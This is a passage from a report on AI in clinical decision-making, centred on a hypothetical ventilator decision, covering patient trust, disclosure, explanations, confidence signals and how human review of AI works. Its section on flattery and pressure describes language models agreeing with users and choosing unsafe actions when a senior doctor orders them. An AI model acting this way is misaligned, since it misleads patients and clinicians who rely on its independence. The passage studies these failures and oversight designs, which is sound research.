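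None of these answers shows calibrated trust, because the questions did not say how accurate the AI was. Someone whose comfort does not depend on accuracy could give the same answer as someone who had thought hard about reliability. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the accuracy and see whether comfort changes with it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy mattered more to participants than any other feature of an AI system, so people can evidently use information about accuracy when they have it. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4 per cent.

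Patients, like radiologists, can think poorly of a machine and still use its answer, so comfort is also a poor guide to what patients do. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that only 4 per cent of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, yet about 14 million American adults say they have skipped a visit to a provider after using it. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that openness to AI in healthcare had fallen from 52 per cent of adults in 2024 to 42 per cent, while 51 per cent had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional.

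### When the doctor consults a machine

Hospital patients more often encounter AI through a doctor who uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in Germany in which people imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In the first, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or an AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. Average trust in the doctor's decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting alone and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

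The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied whether the doctor made her own assessment before looking at the AI's output.

| What the doctor used | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen alongside the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen alongside the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
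| Suggested diagnosis, seen after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only when the doctor saw it alongside the images. In that condition, participants were also the most likely to think she would overlook their unique circumstances. In their comments, many said they feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and one wanted her to give her own view first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

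Doctors' behaviour gives some support to that fear. Patients may put more trust in a doctor who reaches her own judgement before seeing the AI's, but she may also be harder to correct, so the order patients prefer may not produce the best decisions. The dermatologists in Küper's study judged first, and then kept most of the errors that the AI could have corrected.

The participants averaged about 25 years old, and most were employees studying part-time, so older patients with eye disease might respond differently. The stories also described the order in which the doctor worked, which a real patient would learn only if the doctor told her or worked in front of her.

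People's willingness to follow the advice varied less than their trust did. Every story ended with a worrying result that required action, and Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to be cautious. They cite a study by Detjen and colleagues in which people trusted an AI's reading of a mammogram less than a doctor's but were still willing to follow the AI's recommendation to have a biopsy.

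Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes a study in which participants consulted "Dr. Alex", a doctor simulated by AI, and a chatbot then agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation. The consultation was a stress-management therapy session (Shannon, 2026, *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*). The chatbot's agreement raised participants' confidence in the recommendation. Its disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier, but only to participants who found the doctor human-like.

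If the doctor and the machine are about equally accurate, it is reasonable for a patient to become less certain when they disagree, because the patient has little reason to prefer either answer. Seeing the doctor as lazy is harder to justify, since a doctor who disagrees with the machine has not copied its answer. The study is only indirect evidence about how patients would see a real doctor, because a program played the doctor.

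Cheng Chen, who led the research, suggests that a doctor could mention a disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of her tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. That might be enough when the disagreement is minor. But if the machine recommends continuing life support and the doctor wants to stop, this wording would protect the daughter's trust in the doctor by hiding something the daughter needs to know.

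### Why people condemn a machine for ending life support

The wish to be on the safe side may make people less willing to accept a machine's advice to stop treatment. In eight experiments with a total of 5,837 participants, psychologists tested how people judge the same end-of-life decision when an AI doctor or a human doctor makes it. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when the AI doctor chose it than when the human doctor did. The difference remained when the AI only recommended withdrawal.

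The difference disappeared when the doctors kept life support going, and also for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. So people do not simply object to machines in decisions about death. Perhaps a patient's own request makes the decision hers, and it then matters less who carries it out. The unconscious woman on the ventilator cannot make a request, and a preference predictor could only estimate what she would have asked for.

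People disapproved partly because they believed the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. A hospital can use evidence to answer doubts about the AI's competence at estimating survival, but not at recommending that treatment stop. Doubting the AI's ability to explain itself is reasonable if the system gives no reasons, since a patient's daughter can ask a human doctor's reasons for withdrawing treatment and judge the answer.

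People who check a machine's recommendation to withdraw life support but accept without checking its recommendation to continue will miss cases where treatment should have stopped. Months of intensive care can also wrong a patient who would have refused it.

People who disapprove of machines giving moral advice can still be influenced by it. Wolff's participants followed moral advice about equally often whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. A family could be swayed by a machine's recommendation and later condemn the hospital for using it.

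### What a patient would need to know to refuse or object

Most people want to know when AI is involved. In the same Pew survey, reported in Becker's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, 72 per cent of adults called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is used. The figure was 81 per cent for diagnoses and 56 per cent for scheduling. Sixty-three per cent would also like more say over how AI is used in their care. University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* describes a November 2025 survey of 3,000 adults in which only 14 to 16 per cent required neither notification nor permission.

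CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 46 per cent of respondents to a Pew survey did not know whether AI had ever played a part in their care. Schaffernak and colleagues note that there is no established standard for telling patients how clinicians use AI.

A line on an admission form saying that the hospital uses AI would satisfy a demand for disclosure but would not help the daughter to refuse or contest anything. For the decision about the ventilator, she would need to know:

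- before the doctor sees any output, that the doctor plans to use the system, and what will happen if she says no;
- whether it will estimate her mother's survival, predict her mother's wishes, recommend a decision, or do all of these;
- which facts about her mother it used, so that she can correct a wrong age or add something it left out;
- how accurate its survival estimates have been for similar patients, and that no such figure can exist for the recommendation;
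- what the doctor thinks, including any disagreement with the system;
- who can reconsider the decision if she objects.

The first item matters because refusing achieves little after the doctor has read the machine's output. She cannot forget that it put the chance of survival at 40 per cent, and she may not know how far that figure has moved her own estimate. The daughter could also refuse only part of the output. She might want the survival estimate but decline a recommendation, which would keep the evidence and let the people involved weigh survival against burden.

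Refusing a machine's help can also harm the patient. Physicians in the CORA study were right more often with the program than without it, so a patient who is told the risks of using such a program should also be told that her physician may be right less often without it.

Asking permission for every program would produce a stack of forms that few people read. A notice is probably enough for a scheduling tool, but a system that helps decide whether treatment continues calls for a conversation with the patient. The University of Michigan similarly recommends that healthcare organisations consider consent arrangements that vary with the risk and the use. Any disclosure may reduce trust, as some of the experiments that Schaffernak and colleagues review found, which gives hospitals a motive to say little. But patients can't adjust their trust to how reliable a machine is if they don't know it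 is being used.

### What a promise of human review is worth

The promise that a doctor can overrule the machine reassures patients most. CHAI, an American coalition that develops guidance for health AI, reports that oversight reassures the public, especially about the uses people trust least. In the West Health-Gallup survey, acceptance was about six times as high when a doctor could override the AI's decisions as when no doctor reviewed them.

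A doctor's review can reassure patients much more than it protects them. In the CORA study, physicians introduced more errors during review than they removed. Those physicians were answering written questions, and a doctor who can examine the patient may do better. But patients told that a doctor reviews every decision will probably assume this reduces errors, and the hospital may never have checked whether it does. Only 20 per cent of the clinicians in the West Health-Gallup survey had received any formal training in AI.

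Human review can benefit patients even when it catches few errors. A doctor can listen to an objection, explain a decision and arrange a second opinion, and the Belgian patients wanted a person who would take responsibility. The hospital should say which of these benefits it is offering. If it claims that review prevents mistakes, it could publish how many known errors its reviewers caught in tests. The override rate alone would not be enough evidence, because a low rate could mean either that the machine makes few errors or that reviewers are not checking closely.

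In a contested decision, the doctor's power to override the machine may not help the patient's side. Suppose the woman on the ventilator had an estimated 60 per cent chance of survival. The hospital system's threshold for continuing treatment is 50 per cent and the doctor's is 67, so the system would recommend continuing, as the daughter wants, but the doctor could overrule it and end treatment. To protect what she sees as her mother's interests, the daughter needs a way to challenge the doctor as well as the machine.

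## What the system shows: explanations, confidence and hidden value judgements

The daughter and the doctor can challenge a machine only on what it shows them. Many systems now display reasons and a confidence level with their answers, partly so that people can catch mistakes, but this information can also make a mistake more persuasive.

### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation helps a reviewer judge an answer only if it tends to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system is right 73 per cent of the time, and a doctor finds 80 per cent of its explanations convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. When she finds an explanation convincing, the chance that the answer is right is still 73 per cent. If she were convinced by 80 per cent of the explanations for right answers but only 40 per cent of those for wrong ones, a convincing explanation would raise that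 chance to 84 per cent and an unconvincing one would lower it to 47 per cent.

People who are guessing often hesitate or hedge, which warns the listener, but a language model can write an equally fluent case for a right or wrong answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how this affects 257 medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 prescribing questions from an exam bank, each with five possible drugs and one right answer. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4 per cent of the time.

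The students were randomly assigned to four groups. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, and two saw the two most likely drugs with a probability for each. In each pair, one group also saw an explanation. For a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides (a fat in the blood), GPT-4o gave atorvastatin 70 per cent and fenofibrate 30 per cent, and its explanation included a reasonable argument for each. The table shows the average share of points that students gave to the right drug in their final answers.

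| What students saw | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Averaged over both formats, explanations raised the students' rate of right answers by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, the overall gain was about 3.3 points. The losses were mainly among students who had started with the right answer. After wrong advice, they still chose the right drug 35.7 per cent of the time without an explanation, but only 21.3 per cent of the time with one. Explanations helped most when students had started with a wrong answer and received right advice, raising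 their rate of right answers from 74.6 to 88.4 per cent.

Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students from misleading explanations. But when the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 if they saw a single drug, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. The published standard errors suggest that the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. When wrong advice came with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still did better than those who saw a single drug (11.6 against 7.3 per cent).

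The probabilities may have helped so little because they contained little information. When GPT-4o reported more than 85 per cent confidence, its advice was right 74.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as its overall accuracy.

Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only to less competent doctors, who gain most from them. Students' answers to exam questions are limited support for that policy. The suggestion also treats an explanation purely as a means to a right answer, but the daughter of the woman on the ventilator needs reasons so that she can object to them.

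### Reasons a reader can check

Experienced doctors may cope better with explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group's accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, and 7.2 points higher than that of the group given little or no explanation.

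Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent when they saw a bare diagnosis. The model's own diagnoses were also more accurate in the step-by-step version (80 per cent against 75). That version's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all three versions tested were right or all three were wrong.

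Radiologists over-relied on GPT-4 most when it listed five possible diagnoses. They followed the list's leading diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so these rates are based on few errors.

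The radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the scan, which may be why step-by-step reasoning did not make its errors more persuasive than a diagnosis alone did. If so, explanations are most useful when they point to something the reader can check. A doctor can check whether the woman's pupils react to light, but can't check in the same way whether further treatment would be against her interests.

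### Calibrated confidence

A system's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so nobody can judge it from a single answer.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70 per cent confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. The second reports 90 per cent confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50 per cent for the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence shows which answers are more likely to be right. A doctor who would be right 60 per cent of the time on either group could accept the first 50 answers and use her own judgement on the rest. She would then get 75 right (45 + 30), compared with 60 on her own and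 70 for the system alone.

She would also accept five wrong answers, because one in ten of the confident answers is wrong. If the system were overconfident about patients like hers, she would accept more wrong answers, and nothing on the screen would warn her.

An experiment with logic puzzles gives some idea of how people respond when an AI's confidence is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. In eight puzzles the AI had high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven this was reversed, and in the other five its confidence was moderate. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when confidence matched correctness and by 2 when it was reversed. Participants tended to accept wrong answers given with high confidence and reject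 right answers given with low confidence.

These participants were not clinicians, and the simulated AI was misleading far more often than any product a hospital would buy. Still, the result suggests that people use confidence signals, so an inaccurate signal can make their decisions worse.

### A traffic light for medical advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a confidence signal in a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, a confidence signal shown as a percentage and a traffic light. The signal was based on the average rating that three language models from different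 families gave the recommendation.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for confidence signals in medicine so far, though the interval allows for a very small benefit. The score combines sound and flawed recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily. The physicians also received the test result and the traffic light together, so either might have produced most of the gain.

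The planted errors probably made the task easier for the traffic light. When researchers insert a mistake into one model's advice, three other models have a good chance of detecting it. A model's own mistakes are more likely to come from cases that are hard for all the models, so the others may make the same mistakes. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to trust green would be less likely to check.

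The trial's designers seem to have anticipated this. According to the protocol by Qazi and colleagues, a green light meant that the three models' combined confidence was 100 per cent, but it still came with a standard warning to double-check. The warning is appropriate, but doctors tend to stop reading a message that never changes. A hospital would do better to tell them how many green answers had turned out to be wrong.

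On an ethically contested decision, a green light would mean only that several models favoured the same option, perhaps because they learned from similar texts.

### How a recommendation hides a value judgement

A recommendation to stop ventilation depends on a judgement about how much chance of survival is enough to justify continuing, but its explanation can leave that judgement out. The explanation might include only the patient's 40 per cent chance of survival and the prospect of a slow recovery. A reader could check both claims without noticing that the recommendation also depends on a value judgement.

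Developers of a rule-based program may have written the threshold down, and a hospital can ask them for it. A language model learns how to weigh survival against burden in training, perhaps without anyone having chosen the weighting. A hospital can still estimate that weighting by giving the model the same case many times and changing only the chance of survival. If the recommendation switches from stopping to continuing at 50 per cent, the model is treating survival as worth twice the burden of further intensive care. The daughter values survival at five times the burden and the doctor at one and a half times, so the model would be applying a value that neither of them holds.

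The choice of which outcome to report can also hide a value judgement. Suppose that of 100 patients like this woman, 40 would be alive after six months and 10 would be able to recognise their families. A system could accurately report either number, but a relative may well decide differently depending on which one they see. The wording can also influence the decision, since the same three weeks on a ventilator can be described as "prolonging the dying process" or "giving her time to recover".

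### Stock answers to altered cases

A model may also carry over a value judgement from a different case. According to Mount Sinai, its researchers and colleagues in Israel tested language models on familiar puzzles and medical ethics dilemmas with altered details, in a study published in July 2025. In one altered case, nobody was refusing treatment, but models still recommended overriding the refusal. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues ran each question ten times on seven models. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they write that the models often "revert to responses rooted in familiar associations".

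A reviewer could easily miss this kind of error, because the ethical argument may be sound for the original dilemma. To catch it, she would have to notice that the refusal isn't in the record. The researchers chose the alterations to cause mistakes, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary patients, and newer models may do better on the same cases. Hospitals can use the same method. If someone adds a signed statement that the woman would want ventilation to continue, and the system still recommends stopping in the same words, it is probably not using the statement.

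### Unstable and confident moral answers

Two hospitals that use different models may also get different moral advice. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 fictional dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. They gave each dilemma to five models three times and asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1.

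| Model | Answered yes | Gave the same answer all three times | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

On average, two models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Had they answered at random but said yes as often as they did, they would have agreed a little over half the time. Llama, a small and old model, accounted for all the statistically significant differences in how often models said yes. The typical scenario was only 18 words long, so models may have disagreed in some cases because they assumed different facts.

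The confidence figures are harder to defend. Mitsuyama and colleagues did not calculate calibration, which is impossible without reference answers to the dilemmas. Nor were the more confident models reliably more consistent. The least confident model never changed its answer, while the most confident one changed its answer in a tenth of the cases. A doctor who sees a model report 95 per cent confidence that withdrawing treatment is right might treat that figure like 95 per cent confidence in a diagnosis, even though no record of past results could support the ethical judgement.

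A hospital also cannot assume that a model always leans in the same direction and correct for it. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites earlier research in which commercial models tended to allocate more care than patients needed, but its own tests found no such consistent tendency. In an intensive-care dilemma, the models were stricter than people about using one patient's organs to save others, but closer to people's views on the remaining options.

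### Flattery and pressure

Language models also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Mitsuyama and colleagues mention the risk that a model will go along with an ethically questionable request.

Researchers have tested whether models give in to pressure in medical settings, a behaviour closely related to flattery. The supplement to *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* (Omar) describes hospital scenarios in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as starting a procedure without consent to keep to schedule. Models chose between two unsafe and two safe responses. They chose the most harmful response 8.8 per cent of the time with neutral wording and 10.5 per cent when a senior doctor ordered them to comply. A short reminder about safety lowered these figures to 6.1 and 6.8 per cent.

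The order therefore made a modest difference, and the reminder made a larger one. The 8.8 per cent is more worrying, because the models were under no special pressure. These scenarios had clearly wrong answers, however. A model may give way to the user more easily on a contested decision, where it can find a respectable argument for whichever side the user seems to favour.

Suppose the daughter asks the model whether her mother deserves more time, and the doctor asks it whether it is kind to go on. A flattering model could say yes to the daughter and advise the doctor to stop. Each would come to the next meeting believing that an independent adviser agreed with them. The hospital can check for this by asking the question both ways and comparing the answers. It can also withhold the user's opinion until the model has produced its own assessment, which the trial by Everett and colleagues evidently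 failed to do.

### What a system should show on a contested decision

These problems suggest five practices for a system that advises on life support. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from questions that have right answers.

| Practice | In the ventilator case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the forecast from the values | Show the 40 per cent estimate without a recommendation attached | Untested in these experiments |
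| Show confidence only where someone can check it | Give the accuracy of past survival estimates, and no percentage for the moral answer | Confidence signals helped in the trial by Qazi and colleagues; leaving out the moral percentage is untested |
| Show the strongest alternative | Put the best case for continuing beside the best case for stopping | Mixed results on factual questions |
| State what would change the answer | Give the chance of survival at which the advice would switch | Untested in these experiments |
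| Decline to conclude, or hand over | Leave the weighing to the people involved | Untested in these experiments |

The first practice is the most important, because it lets people defer to the system on the forecast alone. Instead of making a recommendation, the system could report that at a 40 per cent chance of survival, continuing treatment makes sense for anyone who values survival at more than two and a half times the burden of treatment. Few families would want to hear it in those words, but a doctor could ask them what the woman would have been willing to go through for that chance.

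Showing an alternative has drawbacks as well as benefits. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, students who saw a second drug and probabilities, without an explanation, put 7.8 points more on the right answer after wrong advice than students who saw one drug. After right advice they put 3.3 points less, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The list of five diagnoses in the radiology study did worse. On a contested decision, a good argument for the other side has a different purpose. It would help the daughter understand why the doctor disagrees with her, which none of these studies measured.

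An explanation that included what would change the model's answer would reveal the threshold and let people test it. If, according to the explanation, the model would advise continuing treatment at a 60 per cent chance of survival, a hospital can enter that figure and check whether it does. The hospital should run this test before relying on the explanation, because a model's description of its own reasoning may be inaccurate.

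Declining to conclude is not neutral, because ventilation usually continues if the system makes no recommendation, and that suits the daughter better than the doctor. The system should therefore still give the forecast and the arguments, and leave only the weighing to people. Models may not do this unprompted. When Mitsuyama and colleagues told their models to answer yes or no, they got a valid answer 897 times out of 900. The only refusals came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a single case.

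Developers' published standards for their general-purpose models overlap with parts of this list. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty, avoid flattery and describe the main views fairly where people disagree. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude models should express calibrated uncertainty, give balanced information on contested questions and respect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. Both documents describe how the developers want their models to behave and are not evidence that the models behave that way. Neither prescribes a format for a life-support decision, so a hospital that wants the forecast kept separate from the recommendation would have to specify that itself and test whether the system complies.

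## Working arrangements that keep the reviewer's judgement effective

A well-designed display helps only a reviewer who can act on it. Suppose a doctor has to approve 120 of a system's outputs in a shift. Reading the record behind each one takes three minutes, so she needs six hours. If the hospital gives her one hour, she has 30 seconds for each output and will approve most of them without checking.

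### What a reviewer needs

To change a bad decision, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine, the competence to interpret it, enough time, the authority to act, and an employer who does not punish her for disagreeing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cover these needs with four conditions:

- causal power: she can change what happens;
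- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- self-control: she can choose an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

Each is a matter of degree, and a doctor checking insulin doses needs more of them than a clerk checking appointment times.

Causal power fails when the reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A nurse has a pseudo-option if she can click "disagree" but the order goes to the pharmacy anyway. Epistemic access fails if she sees only the machine's summary of a patient's record, because she can't notice what the summary left out. It also fails if she lacks expertise or has never seen the system make a mistake. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better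 at spotting them later.

Exhaustion and boredom weaken self-control. A very reliable system can make this worse, because people who see no errors for months come to think checking is pointless. Reviewers who intend to check carefully may also fail to because their roles conflict, for example when the doctor who reviews a recommendation to stop treatment is also responsible for freeing beds. Paperwork can discourage overrides too. A doctor who must file a report after every override, and doubts that she can justify one, may let a bad output stand. But having to explain oneself can also make people more attentive, so scrapping the reports is not an obvious remedy. A hospital could instead ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances as well, so that agreeing is not always the easier choice.

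The design of the reviewer's job also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to research on work design and recommends giving reviewers a stimulating task and some autonomy. In a drone-oversight experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. These findings concern feelings rather than performance, but a reviewer who feels that nothing depends on her has little reason to look closely.

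### Judging before seeing the advice

Many proposals for protecting a reviewer's independence start by having the doctor record her own answer before she sees the software's advice. She then decides whether to change her mind. This adds a step to every case.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two orders in experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who each assessed 12 images of skin. The public distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, and the physicians named up to three possible diagnoses. In the human-first version, participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. In the AI-first version, they answered with the advice in view, then reconsidered after it was removed.

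Whether the AI went first made no clear difference to final accuracy. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval extending to 9 points in one direction and 5 in the other. Order had more effect on deference. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw explanations written by a language model, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI went first. Among the public, it was about 8 points higher on average, which could have been chance.

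This measure can count physicians as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Without help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5 per cent of images. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would still miss all of two or three images about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and so be counted as deferential. Random assignment should have spread such physicians evenly between the two orders, so this flaw doesn't explain the 19-point gap. But it makes the label a poor guide to whether any individual physician deferred. The physicians' low unaided accuracy also weakens another finding, that wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, because they would have got few diagnoses right without it.

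Other evidence on whether clinicians should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's advice is sparse and does not favour judging first. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Only one compared the two orders, and its participants performed better when they saw the AI's advice first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who consulted GPT-4 first also scored slightly higher.

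A recorded first judgement lets a hospital measure how much reviewers rely on the machine, as the CORA study did, and find the disputed cases that deserve a closer look. These uses are a stronger argument for judging first than greater accuracy is.

### The machine as a second opinion

Doctors who form an opinion before seeing an AI's advice often keep it when the AI disagrees. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or endoscopy images, then saw advice from an AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. The advice contradicted their first opinion in 27 per cent of cases, and they kept that opinion in 72 per cent of those. Rejecting right advice was a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice, as it was for Küper's dermatologists.

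Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points according to the paper's results, or by 2 according to its abstract. The study compared the same people's answers before and after the advice, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each case twice. Accuracy rose even in two simulations where the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

Cabitza and colleagues propose that hospitals and regulators use a score called appropriate reliance, which averaged 28 per cent, a level they class as poor. The score is harsher than it looks because, when doctor and machine are both right from the start, the doctor gets credit only if their confidence then rises. Doctors also get credit for disagreements they resolve correctly. But at a disagreement rate of 27 per cent, a doctor who resolved every disagreement correctly and whose confidence never changed would score 27 per cent, which also ranks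 as poor. Hospitals would learn more from the two separate rates calculated for the CORA study.

### Forced pauses

A hospital can also slow the reviewer down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they used an AI's advice. Participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient, with the last row calculated from the other two.

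| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When people were forced to think, they followed 48 per cent of the wrong advice, down from 64 per cent. But they also seem to have made less use of right advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The three methods of forcing thought worked about equally well. People who enjoy demanding thought gained most, while the gain for others was small enough to be due to chance.

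If the same rates applied to a machine that was right 95 per cent of the time, forced thinking would lower accuracy by almost 4 percentage points, because there would be so little wrong advice to resist. That figure is only illustrative, since the participants were not clinicians and it is uncertain how much accuracy falls when the advice is right. A 30-second delay on each of 120 outputs would also take an hour of the doctor's shift, so a hospital has most reason to impose a delay where a wrong decision would do severe or irreversible harm.

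### A second human when the two disagree

When a doctor and a machine disagree, a second doctor can settle the matter. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question each doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The first doctor and the machine will disagree in 29 per cent of cases. If the second doctor decides only those cases, without knowing who gave which answer, about 91 per cent of all decisions will be right, which is better than any of the three could do alone. The second doctor would not see the 3 per cent of cases where the first doctor and the machine make the same mistake. Real errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

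Xu and colleagues suggest calling a second doctor when the AI's advice significantly changes a doctor's first assessment. This would catch doctors who abandon a correct answer, but not those who keep a wrong one despite the advice. The professionals in Cabitza's simulations kept their first answer in most disagreements. Leivaditis and colleagues propose explicit discussion of any disagreement between the clinical team and the machine, with no automatic deference to either side. Their rule covers both kinds of error, but only if the first doctor makes a judgement before seeing the advice. If she sees the advice first and goes along with it, there is no disagreement to discuss. Neither group tested its proposal.

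### Review concentrated on selected cases

A reviewer who sees fewer outputs can spend longer on each and is better able to find out what she needs to know. Sending her only the doubtful cases can raise accuracy, as earlier calculations showed. But this depends on selecting the right cases, and a hospital can't judge the selection by looking only at the selected cases. It also needs to review a random sample of the rest. If 2 per cent of the unselected outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one error.

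Sterz and colleagues describe a method that limits both the cases a reviewer sees and the answers she can choose. The machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine decides alone; otherwise, a human chooses from the set. For some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. But if the chosen probability is 95 per cent, the right answer may be missing in up to one case in 20, and a doctor who recognises it cannot select it. The restriction trades some of the doctor's causal power over the outcome for fewer mistakes, so a hospital that uses it should let doctors choose an answer outside the set if they give a reason.

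Developers could also hide advice that is likely to mislead. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 knee-ligament cases, and AI support raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors. The researchers estimated that withholding the AI's riskiest outputs could cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent, which would prevent roughly seven errors in every 1,000 assessments. The benefit depends on how well developers can predict which outputs will mislead.

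### Finding out whether review works

Hospitals often look first at the override rate because the software records it automatically. That rate alone can hide a serious problem. The table shows two invented wards where reviewers override 2 per cent of 1,000 outputs.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 15 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 12 | 11 |
| Right outputs they overturn | 8 | 9 |
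| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Final decisions that are right | 98.9% | 90.2% |

Two wards can have the same override rate even if one has a good machine and attentive reviewers, while the other has a worse machine and reviewers who miss 89 of its 100 errors.

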